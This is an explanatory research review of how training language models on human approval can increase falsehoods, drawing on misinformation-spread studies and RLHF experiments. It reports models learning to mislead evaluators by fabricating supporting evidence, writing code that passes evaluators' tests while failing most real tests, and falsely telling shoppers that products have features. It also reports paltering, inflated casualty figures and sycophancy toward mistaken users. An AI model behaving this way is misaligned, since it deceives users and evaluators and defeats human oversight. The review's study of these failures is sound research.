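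Models can make a claim sound less certain as well as more certain when they relay it. Ghafouri and Ferrara used ten texts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain, and all of them ended up moderately confident. Readers then rated the relayed versions as more credible than the originals, by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale for a tentative text and 0.90 for an assertive one. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, each step up in stated confidence raised belief. Ghafouri and Ferrara's originals may have sounded odd at both extremes, since the most assertive one called its claims a "mathematical fact". Readers may like confidence only until it sounds like bluster.

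### From remembering to approving

An evaluator usually has the answer on the screen and never has to retell it, so advantages that depend on memory should mostly disappear. Social details and slightly counterintuitive ideas are therefore poor candidates for credulity weaknesses, because the best evidence for both comes from recall. Memory may still matter when a user rates a long conversation at the end, or when an annotator compares two answers too long to keep in mind.

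Effects on attention can remain, but they could help or hurt a false answer. An alarming sentence may dominate an evaluator's impression, or it may be the one sentence the evaluator checks.

Threats also have an advantage that doesn't depend on memory. In five studies reported in *Threat-related information suggests competence*, Boyer and Parren asked people which of two sources knew more, when only one had mentioned a danger. People tended to pick the source that gave the warning. This resembles an evaluator's choice between two answers, and it adds to the evidence that people believe warnings more readily than good news. However, the studies measured judgments of competence and did not compare a false warning with a true reassurance. A researcher could make that comparison with two groups of evaluators, one judging with both answers in view and the other judging from memory the next day.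 If false warnings had an advantage only in the second group, they would pose little danger in ordinary rating work.

In Lyons and Kashima's research on stereotypes, speakers favoured expected details when they wanted a listener to understand them. RLHF can similarly train a model to favour expected details, because evaluators who check answers for plausibility also favour what they expect.

### What the base policy inherits

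Even if memory has no effect on an evaluator's choice, it can affect which false answers the evaluator sees, because models learned from the stories people remembered and cared to write down. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (2024) similarly concludes from the ChatGPT experiments that the biases psychologists measure in the laboratory also seem to have shaped the text on the internet. Some falsehoods are therefore more common than others when training on approval begins, and under light pressure a common error can grow faster than a rare one with a larger reward gap.

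The size of this head start is uncertain. Most chain experiments measure what a model keeps from a text it has just received, and a model that keeps a warning in a summary may not invent one when a user asks whether a food is safe. Ambiguous stories would be a better test. A researcher could give them to the same model before post-training, after it has learned from example conversations, and after RLHF. If the base model tends to describe a theft where the final model describes a kind man helping with a bag, and most of the change comes in the last stage, then training on approval is replacing an inherited bias towards alarm with one towards reassurance.

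## What the spread of false news shows

In transmission chain experiments, a few hundred people retell stories that a researcher chose. On social media, millions of people choose what to pass on, and a developer could train a model on their likes and shares. The spread of false news therefore gives some idea of what such a model would learn.

### False and true stories on Twitter

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, followed stories on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. They counted cascades, each made up of a tweet that made a claim and all the retweets that descended from it. Their data held about 126,000 cascades, which about 3 million people spread in more than 4.5 million tweets.

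To determine which stories were true, the researchers searched for replies that linked to one of six fact-checking sites, such as Snopes and PolitiFact. They gave the original tweet the site's verdict, then looked for other tweets with the same text, picture or link. When two sites had checked the same claim, their verdicts agreed at least 95% of the time. The researchers also removed the 13% of accounts that a detection program classified as bots.

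| | False | True |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stories | 1,699 | 490 |
| Cascades | 82,605 | 24,409 |
| Cascades with at least one retweet | 39% | 25% |
| Most people in one cascade | 46,895 | 1,649 |

(The remaining stories were partly true and partly false.)

Most tweets, true or false, attracted no retweets. Among those that spread, false stories went further and faster. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. People who spread false stories had fewer followers on average, were less active and had joined Twitter more recently, so differences between the accounts do not explain why false stories spread further and faster.

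The study's most famous result is that people were 70% more likely to retweet a falsehood than a true story, after the researchers controlled for features of the original account. More precisely, the odds of a retweet were 1.71 times as high. That ratio implies a 16% retweet rate for false stories if the rate for true ones is 10%, and a 63% rate if it is 50%.

The ratio can be converted into a reward gap. Suppose a user sees one true and one false story, decides about each separately, and retweets exactly one. At odds of 1.71 to 1, they retweet the false story 63% of the time. A reward model trained on such choices would learn a reward gap of about 0.54 in favour of the false stories.

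### Measuring novelty

Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that people were sharing false stories because they were new. To test this, they selected about 4,800 users who had retweeted a rumour and sampled about 25,000 tweets from the accounts those users followed, all from the 60 days before the retweet. A topic model, which is a program that groups words that tend to occur together, then described every tweet as a mixture of 200 topics. The more a rumour's mixture differed from those of the earlier tweets, the more novel it was for that user. One of the three measures was

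novelty = 1 − cosine similarity

where the similarity is 1 if two mixtures are identical and 0 if they have no topic in common. Suppose a user's feed is 90% sport and 10% politics. A rumour with the same mixture has a novelty of 0, and a rumour that is 20% sport and 80% politics has a novelty of 0.65. False rumours were more novel than true ones on all three measures.

This method detects subjects that are new to a reader, not startling claims. A false report of a footballer's death could have a novelty of 0 in a feed full of football. The replies better show what readers felt. Vosoughi and colleagues counted words associated with eight emotions and found more surprise and disgust in replies to false stories, and more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust in replies to true ones, with the largest difference in surprise. Replies to false stories also contained 13% more words of disagreement,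 though such words were rare in all replies. The researchers do not claim that novelty caused the retweets.

### The stories that fact-checkers choose

The study included a true story only if a fact-checker had chosen to investigate it. This excluded most true news, such as undisputed election results. The study therefore compares false rumours with true stories that somebody had reason to question.

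As a check, Vosoughi and colleagues used a program to detect stories spreading on Twitter and kept 169 that none of the six sites had examined. Three students independently judged whether each was true. In this sample, 27% of false cascades and 16% of true ones had at least one retweet, so false stories still spread more than true ones. But the program could find only rumours that were already spreading, so the sample still did not represent news in general.

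Another way of choosing stories reverses the result. *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* (2022) examined tweets that volunteers had checked in Birdwatch, the pilot programme that became Community Notes. Misleading tweets received about 37% fewer retweets than those that were not misleading. This may be partly because the volunteers tended to check accounts with many followers, while professional fact-checkers tend to check posts by less influential people.

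The size of the difference also depends on how strictly researchers filter out bots. With the standard filter, the share of cascades with at least one retweet was 13 percentage points higher for false stories than for true ones, but with a stricter filter that removed 27% of accounts, it was only 5 points higher. Some of the additional accounts removed by the stricter filter must have belonged to real people, since the same program labels 96% of all accounts as bots at its strictest setting, so it is hard to tell how much of the original difference came from bots. Vosoughi and colleagues conclude that bots helped true and false stories about equally.

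Their finding that false stories spread in longer chains from person to person, while true ones relied more on a single account reaching many people at once, has held up less well. Large cascades tend to have longer chains whatever they are about. When Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, compared only cascades of the same size, the differences in shape between true and false news disappeared. Differences between videos, images, news and petitions remained, so the method could detect differences in shape. The shapes are also uncertain because Twitter attributes every retweet to the original poster, so researchers have to infer who copied whom. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) warns that the potential for error increases with cascade size.

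This criticism does not affect the difference in size. Juul and Ugander suggest that limiting false news may only require making it less "infectious", meaning less likely to spread from each person who sees it. For training on approval, infectiousness matters more than the shape of a cascade, because infectiousness corresponds to the reward gap and cascade shape has no counterpart in training.

### Later evidence from other platforms

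*Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) is the broadest recent comparison. It covers nearly 11 million posts with links to news sites, most of them from January 2024, on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. The researchers compared posts by the same user, so differences in followers or writing skill could not explain the results. On all seven platforms, links to lower-quality sites received more likes and shares than links to higher-quality ones. Across all platforms combined, the difference in engagement between the lowest and highest quality was about 7%.

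This advantage is much smaller than the one Vosoughi and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. Mosleh and colleagues rated the reliability of whole sites, not the truth of individual stories. The pattern seems to arise mainly because well-known outlets such as the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* do poorly, rather than because unreliable sites do especially well. Reliable sites still receive most of the total engagement because people post far more links to them.

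Ranking algorithms affect how many reactions a post receives. According to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), reactions to news on Facebook fell by 78% over that period, while reactions to other pages rose. Reactions to low-quality sources fell especially sharply, and they rose the most when the company reversed course in 2025. But algorithms cannot fully explain the pattern Mosleh and colleagues found, because it was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts chronologically.

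Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, examined how an algorithm can add to the advantage. The 2023 version of X's algorithm predicted how likely a user was to react to a post in various ways, then added up the predictions. Leaving out the other terms, the score was

score = 13.5 × P(reply) + 1 × P(retweet) + 0.5 × P(like)

Suppose one post has a 1% chance of a reply, 2% of a retweet and 10% of a like, which gives it a score of 0.205. Another has no chance of a reply, but a 6% chance of a retweet and a 30% chance of a like. It ranks higher, with a score of 0.21, even though a reply counts 27 times as much as a like.

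In Li and Gao's data from the 2024 American election, replies made up 33% of the engagement with tweets linking to low-credibility sites, compared with 46% for high-credibility sites with the same total engagement. In their simulation, changing the weights did little to reduce the extra exposure of low-credibility tweets and sometimes increased it. Holding back any tweet that was unlikely to attract enough replies and quotations worked much better. Li and Gao treat replies as a sign of thought, which is debatable because many replies are angry.

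Adding weighted scores from different reward models creates the same problem, because a model can make up for a low accuracy score with a high score on users' heart reactions.

### Threats, gossip and outrage

Acerbi (2019), in *Cognitive attraction and online misinformation*, suggests that false news has an advantage because its writers don't have to stick to the facts, so they can include whatever readers find appealing. Nobody needs to plan this, because sites that publish dull made-up stories may lose their readers and close.

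Acerbi checked the ten most prominent articles from each of 26 sites known for hoaxes for features that make stories appealing. Of these 260 articles, 49% were negative and 9% positive. Half contained striking social information, such as cheating or alliances, and 48% involved celebrities, most of whom were politicians. Threats appeared in 28%, sexual content in 17%, something disgusting in 15%, and a slightly counterintuitive idea in 13%.

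Acerbi did not code any true news for comparison, so we can't tell from his figures whether these features are more common in false stories. Ordinary newspapers also report often on politicians and accidents. Comparing political articles with the rest is more informative. Leaving aside social information and celebrities, 57% of the non-political articles had at least one of the appealing features, compared with 19% of the political ones. Political falsehoods may depend less on shock than on supporting the reader's side.

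Headlines also provide evidence on negativity. In 2023, Robertson and colleagues analysed thousands of experiments in which the website Upworthy had shown readers different headlines for the same story, so any difference in clicks must have come from the wording. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word increased the click rate by 2.3%. People click before they read the story, so this is evidence about attention rather than belief.

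In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (2024), McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues studied moral outrage, a mixture of anger and disgust at perceived wrongdoing. They analysed more than a million links on Facebook and about 44,500 tweets, and found that links to unreliable sources provoked more outrage than links to trustworthy ones. In one comparison, where the same Twitter users had posted both kinds of link, the odds that a response expressed outrage were 1.57 times as high for unreliable sources.

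Posts that provoked more outrage tended to get more shares, whether the source was reliable or not. On Twitter, the link between outrage and sharing was stronger for unreliable sources in two datasets but weaker in a third. Outrage therefore seems to help false news spread mainly because false news provokes more of it, and less because anger makes people more careless about falsehoods.

### A small number of very active users

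Counting posts exaggerates how many people spread false news. *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* reports that, in the five months before the election, 25% of tweets linking to news outlets linked to fake or extremely biased news. Adjusting for how often each user tweeted lowered the share to 12%. In the data that Vosoughi and colleagues collected, one account started 4,717 false cascades, or 6% of the total.

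Exposure is even more concentrated. Grinberg and colleagues reported in 2019 that 1% of the American voters they followed on Twitter accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources during the 2016 campaign, and 0.1% accounted for nearly 80% of shares from those sources.

This matters when developers train on thumbs-up data, because users who react often have more influence on the reward model. Suppose 1% of users give half of all reactions and favour some falsehood 90% of the time, while everyone else favours it 20% of the time. Then 55% of the recorded judgements favour the falsehood, compared with about 21% if every user counted equally. This kind of training can therefore reinforce a falsehood with a small but devoted following. Paid annotators are less of a problem, because the developer decides how many answers each of them judges.

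### Sharing without believing

Many people share stories they haven't read. McLoughlin and colleagues found that Facebook links that drew more angry reactions were also shared more often by people who hadn't opened them. Other emotional reactions had a similar effect.

The same researchers ran two experiments with headlines that Snopes had checked. Half the headlines were true, and some provoked much more outrage than others. When 730 participants rated how likely they were to share each headline, they gave the more outrageous ones higher ratings, and truth made no significant difference. Another 745 participants rated the headlines' accuracy and gave the true ones higher ratings. Outrage did not significantly change how well they told true headlines from false ones, although the estimate was imprecise.

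Because different people did the two tasks, the experiments cannot show that anyone would share a headline they themselves thought false. They do show that it matters a great deal whether people are asked to judge a headline's accuracy or to decide whether to share it. People who could have recognized many of the falsehoods did not use that ability when deciding what to share. In 2021, Pennycook, Rand and colleagues also found that whether a headline was true had a large effect on judgements of accuracy but little effect on what people said they would share. Drawing people's attention to accuracy improved the quality of the news they shared afterwards, which suggests that many had not been thinking about it.

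McLoughlin and colleagues doubt that such reminders would do much to stop people from sharing outrageous stories. People may share one to show loyalty to a group or to take a moral stand, and if it turns out to be false, they can say they only meant it was outrageous if true. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) compares sharing to gossip and adds that even sincere belief in false stories would not explain why people share them more eagerly than true ones.

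Belief still matters, however. *Believability and Harmfulness Shape the Virality of Misleading Social Media Posts* (2023) found that, among tweets Birdwatch volunteers had marked as misleading, those that spread widely tended to be easy to believe and not especially harmful. People may decline to share a story they find too implausible, or scrutinize one that alarms them. But a falsehood's popularity is weak evidence that an evaluator would mark it as correct.

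### Rewarding engagement and rewarding answers

The findings on novelty, negativity and outrage apply most directly to a model that writes headlines or posts and is rewarded for clicks and shares. Such a model should soon learn to write startling, indignant text, and falsehoods would become more common because such text is easier to write when it doesn't have to be true. A developer who tests the model on a simulated audience might miss this, since the language-model agents in *MOSAIC* (2025) engaged more with factual news than with false news.

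In a private conversation with a chatbot, users have no followers to impress and no group to show loyalty to, so outrage loses much of its purpose. A chatbot rewarded for engagement could still keep them talking with novel or alarming claims. It is less clear whether such claims would also earn a heart or a thumbs-up, because people often give those for warmth and reassurance.

When a model is trained to answer questions and its evaluators judge accuracy, sensational falsehoods should become more common later than plausible misconceptions or invented details. In the headline experiments, people who were asked about accuracy preferred the true headlines, and outrage did not noticeably impair their judgement. Novelty could even make a false answer seem less plausible.

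Agreement with the audience should help under either kind of reward. Mosleh and colleagues found that both left-leaning and right-leaning news received more engagement on platforms where most of the news leaned the same way. In the laboratory, agreement also raised people's belief in headlines and their ratings of chatbots. Agreement is the only feature studied in false news for which there is good evidence of an increase in sharing, belief and approval.

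## Experiments that train or select models for approval

Research on belief, memory and sharing suggests which falsehoods people might reward, but it can't show what a model learns from the reward. Several teams have trained models on approval, or used it to choose between a model's answers, and compared the results with what the model wrote before. It matters whose approval they used, and in two of the main experiments it came from a language model standing in for the audience.

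### Approval without correctness

Wen and colleagues, whose study produced the false answer about open-access journals, trained a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to answer questions about long passages and a programming model of the same size to solve coding problems. Evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether the model had written them before or after RLHF.

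The team tried two reward models for the reading questions. They trained one on people's judgements of arguments about such questions, and the other on the preferences of Chatbot Arena users. For programming, they did not have enough human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, to imitate the evaluators' checks.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
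|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept as correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase means wrong answers to the same questions had become more convincing. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

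Because correctness barely changed, we can estimate how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers. Each additional accepted answer raises approval, but it raises the evaluators' error rate if the answer is wrong and lowers it if the answer is right. If correctness had stayed exactly constant, wrong answers would account for 8.4 of the 9.4 points of approval gained with the general reward model, and for the whole gain in programming. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators accepted more wrong answers and fewer right ones.

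Depending on the setup, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained than before, so a few gullible people could not have produced this result. Evaluators also worked no less hard on the trained model's answers. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions for both versions of the model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

The evaluators' comments help explain how RLHF changed the reading model. It invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the later ones supported its answer. After training, it also picked out genuine passages that seemed to favour the wrong option. It stopped contradicting itself, whereas before training it might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. It still reasoned badly about causes, but evaluators found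 the errors harder to spot.

In programming, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model's code was also more tangled, so evaluators gave up following it and relied on their tests. It contained fewer of the mistakes people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator had written and the untrained model's did not, although the trained model's passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%.

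These tactics match the theory of vigilance's prediction that errors should become rarer in the steps evaluators can follow. The theory also predicted more errors in the premises evaluators can't check. But the model already invented evidence before training, and the clearer effect of training was to make that evidence more convincing rather than more common.

### A dispute about the training setup

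Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of this effect came from faults in the training. Neither reward model for the reading task was given the story that an answer was about. The model being trained was given only the first 482 tokens (words or pieces of words) of stories that average about 5,000. In about 86 to 88% of cases, GPT-4o judged that this opening did not contain enough information to settle the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

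If a model can't find the answer and its reward model can't check it, training can only make the model more persuasive. Chandna and colleagues therefore fixed the setup for the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Their prompts also told the reward model to distrust quotations that did not match the story word for word, which would penalize one of the original model's main tactics. Accuracy rose above 70% during training, compared with about 50% in the original, which is no better than guessing.

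They then hid most of the story again but kept the newer model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore seems to explain why the original model could not improve, and the older model or its prompts seem to help explain why it got slightly worse.

Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study. The repaired model was right more often, but nobody knows whether its remaining errors had become more convincing, which is what the false positive rate measures. They also tested only one of the three setups. In the programming task, the training cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that task.

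Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws were part of the design. People with limited time cannot check a long document for every answer, so a reward model without access to the story imitates their supervision. They added that popular training software often shortens texts and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They still regard the deception as unintended because they neither instructed the model to deceive people nor explicitly rewarded deception.

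This reply is a better defense of running the experiment than of calling its setup standard. The 24-point rise in the false positive rate is best read as an example of what can happen when nothing in the reward distinguishes truth from falsehood, and it may be much larger than ordinary RLHF would produce. But the evaluators in the final test did have the story, and they still judged the trained model's answers less accurately. Developers face a similar lack of evidence whenever nobody can check an answer when rating it.

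Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. Carroll had studied this danger with Williams and other colleagues in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Their doubts concern training on annotators' judgements. Like Wen and colleagues' reward model, a user can often see the answer but not the source.

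### Telling shoppers what they hope to hear

Online shoppers are users of this kind. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a shopping assistant. Its title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for its truth. A customer wanted a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, but could see only the prices of three products. The assistant could also see their specifications, which showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked it, or left the matter open. The table shows what an assistant based on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 told customers before and after RLHF.

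| Specifications for the cheapest product | Assistant said it had the feature | Assistant left it open | Assistant said it lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Left it open | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Lacked the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

An older model, Llama 2, changed in much the same way.

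Training raised the odds of falsely claiming that the product had the feature about 21-fold when the specifications left the matter open, and about 16-fold when the product lacked it. In the formula for RLHF, this multiplier depends on the optimization pressure and the reward gap. Since the pressure was the same in both cases, the two falsehoods must have had similar reward gaps. That makes sense, because a customer who can't see the specifications can't tell a guess from a claim that contradicts them. The calculation is rough because the percentages pool many different prompts.

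The model had not simply become confused about the products. Liang and colleagues estimated its internal belief from the probability it gave to a statement in a multiple-choice question. They then calculated

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between what the model believed and what it claimed. An index of 0 means that claims follow belief perfectly, or reverse it perfectly, as a consistent liar's would. An index of 1 means that the two are unrelated. It rose from 0.38 to 0.67, so claims had come loose from belief without turning into systematic lies.

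In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers during training in place of humans. It talked to the assistant, decided whether to buy, and compared the service with that of another assistant. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training on each kind of advice they studied. In the shopping task, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the real value of the purchases fell, eventually below zero, which on the researchers' scale is worse than buying nothing. This decline did not occur when the simulated customers learned how a purchase had turned out before judging the service.

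The experiment therefore shows what a model learns from customers who mostly believe it and rate it before finding out the truth. People may be warier of a shop's own assistant than Llama was, but they would have no better way to check its claims unless they looked elsewhere.

Liang and colleagues also used an AI judge to look for four misleading styles in the shopping conversations. Paltering increased by 57.8 percentage points and unverified claims by 55.6. Flowery language without content increased by 39.8 points, and vague attributions such as "many experts say" by 26.8. On two other sets of prompts, most of them unrelated to shopping, the increases were only about 4 to 10 points.

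These figures deserve less weight than the figures for false claims about products, because people disagreed about what belonged in each category. Their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge agreed with the majority 70 to 90% of the time, but a majority verdict means little when individuals agree so little. The judge matched people completely only when at least 80% of them agreed.

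If the figures are roughly right, paltering can increase even when evaluators don't check individual claims. Nobody checked them here, and paltering increased about as fast as unsupported claims. The assistant usually had some true and favourable specifications to mention, so it could mislead a customer without inventing anything. Paltering also seemed to do the most damage. After training, it was associated with a fall of 0.89 in the value of the customer's decision, on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.49 before training.

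### Competing for customers, votes and attention

In many markets, people show approval by choosing one message over a rival's. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two eight-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write messages that would be chosen. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people with different biographies, who each chose one.

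El and Zou used two training methods. In the simpler one, rejection sampling, they trained the model on whichever of two answers to each prompt most of this audience preferred, so the selection was light. In the second, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout. GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new items in each setting for five kinds of harmful content.

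| Share of messages with | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.9% | 1.4% / 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% / 2.6% |
| Disinformation (elections) | 5.7% | 7.0% / 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% / 6.4% |
| Populist language (elections) | 26.7% | 30.0% / 29.9% | 23.0% | 24.5% / 25.0% |
| Disinformation (social media) | 1.7% | 4.0% / 4.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% / 5.5% |
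| Encouragement of harmful acts (social media) | 1.6% | 1.7% / 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% / 1.4% |

(The first figure after training is for the simpler method and the second is for text feedback.)

Harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons. In the other two, both for Llama on social media, disinformation fell by 15% with one method and 29% with the other, relative to its starting level. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Misrepresentation in Llama's pitches rose by 14% with text feedback, or about three more pitches in 1,024. The largest relative increase, 188.6% for disinformation in Qwen's posts, was a rise of about three percentage points.

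The abstract combines results from different models and methods, which makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the first comes from the simpler method and the second from text feedback. With the simpler method, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures all come from one trained model. The "increase in sales" is also based on a win rate, with the trained model beating the untrained one in 56.3% of comparisons.

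Populist language rose by more percentage points than any other feature, for both models and both methods, although its relative increase was only 6 to 13%. This fits the theory that light pressure adds most to features already common. The comparison is imperfect because the features come from different tasks and populist statements are not necessarily false.

Disinformation in Qwen's posts grew too much for selection alone to explain. Choosing the better of two posts can at most double the share of a rare feature, so it could have raised the share of posts with disinformation from 1.7% to about 3.3%. The trained models reached 4.0% and 4.8%. The 4.0% could be due to chance, because repeated measurements varied widely, but measurements of the 4.8% hardly varied. Training probably also changed how Qwen wrote, perhaps towards a vivid style in which mistakes are more likely. A model trained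 on randomly chosen posts would show how much of the increase came from the audience's preferences.

El and Zou tested whether the gains in approval held up with real people. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to its win rate with the simulated audience. Falsehoods cannot have been the main reason. GPT-4o flagged them in only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches, and even if all of those pitches had won, they would have added at most 1.3 points to its lead of about six points over an even split.

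The results for harm are less stable. When El and Zou described their simulated audience with facts such as age and income instead of biographies, harmful content fell in 7 of the 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation and populist language still increased every time. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful acts fell slightly. Details of the audience can therefore affect which falsehoods increase while hardly changing how much approval the model gains.

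### Selecting replies that change minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used human participants both to collect training data and to test the result. British adults discussed political issues with models instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion. In later conversations, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This is ordinary best-of-N selection, although the reward was belief change rather than approval.

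Using a reward model to select replies made two open models 2.3 points more persuasive. According to a later version of the paper by Hackenburg and colleagues, the same models shifted opinions by 7.3 points without selection, so the increase was about a third. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on a starting effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which leave the reward model less to choose from (less variance, in the terms of the Price equation).

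When Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasive strategies, the number of factual claims best predicted how persuasive a model would be. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3-point shift in opinion. An instruction to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. It also worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values.

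Fact-checking software rated 81% of all the claims as accurate, but accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When instructed to use information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. Selection by the reward model lowered accuracy less, by 2.2 points in the open models.

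The reward model must have rewarded something besides the number of claims. The open models made only 1.15 more claims per conversation with selection than without it. At 0.3 points each, those claims would explain about 0.35 of the 2.3-point gain.

Inaccuracy itself may not have made the claims more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the whole study, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. A model that has to produce another fact every few seconds may run out of true ones and start making false claims.

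In Costello and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a model restricted to accurate arguments became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. The subject probably explains the difference, since both sides of a policy debate can usually cite true facts, while few true facts support a false theory. Invented evidence should therefore earn the largest reward when the conclusion is false.

Tailoring the argument to the listener made little difference. The researchers gave models people's initial opinions and their reasons for holding them, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics. On average, this added 0.43 points to an effect of about 8.5, and no method of personalization added more than one point. The models had to argue for positions the researchers chose and could not just agree with people, so the result doesn't show that people resist flattery. It suggests that a reward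 model trained on everyone's reactions together would miss little of what makes an argument persuasive.

### Training for warmth

Training for approval can also increase falsehoods indirectly, by rewarding a style that makes them more likely. For example, training on users' heart reactions made Meta's assistant more cheerful. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations with chatbots, rewrote the replies to sound warmer while trying to keep the content, and trained five models to imitate the warmer versions. They used no reward model or ratings, so the results isolate the effect of the style from any preference for falsehood.

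The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. Their error rates rose by an average of 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase across all models and tasks was 7.4 points, although the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30.

The difference grew when agreeing with the user meant being wrong. When a user added a mistaken belief to the question, warm models made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals. The difference was 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad and 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. The models may have learned from the way people write to each other to avoid upsetting someone who is already unhappy. That seems to fit the pattern better than a general tendency to please, which might have had the largest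 effect with admiring users.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same replies. The change in errors ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease, so training on rewritten conversations does not by itself make a model inaccurate. The warm models still did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest one on the knowledge test, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the loss of accuracy.

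The models learned a warm tone from ordinary conversations and then made errors in reply to unrelated questions. Unlike the falsehoods in the covariance formula, these errors did not spread by scoring well. A reward model that scores warm replies higher could therefore increase agreement with false beliefs even if its training data contained no such agreement. The experiment shows only that a warmer tone can cause such errors, not how much warmth a given amount of approval training adds. A developer could measure that by testing each new version for both warmth and accuracy.

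### Reassurance and alarm

The falsehoods that increased in these experiments leaned in different directions. The shopping assistant's false claims shifted almost entirely towards good news. When the specifications left it unclear whether a product had a feature, the assistant's baseless claims that it did quadrupled, while its baseless claims that it didn't fell from 16.8% to 5.8%.

El and Zou's sales pitches show a milder form of the same tendency. The untrained model described a watch case without mentioning its material. After the simpler training, it mentioned "high-quality materials", and after training with text feedback, it described the case as soft, flexible silicone, which the product description doesn't mention. The warm models' errors were often comforting too. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), a warm model responded with interest to the false idea that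 coughing can stop a heart attack, where most models would have dismissed it.

Some of the changes in social media posts and campaign material were alarming. One source article said a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people. The untrained model's post gave no death toll, the model with simpler training gave the correct one, and the model trained with text feedback raised it to 80. In another case, the untrained model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution, while both trained versions also described an "assault" on it by the "radical progressive left".

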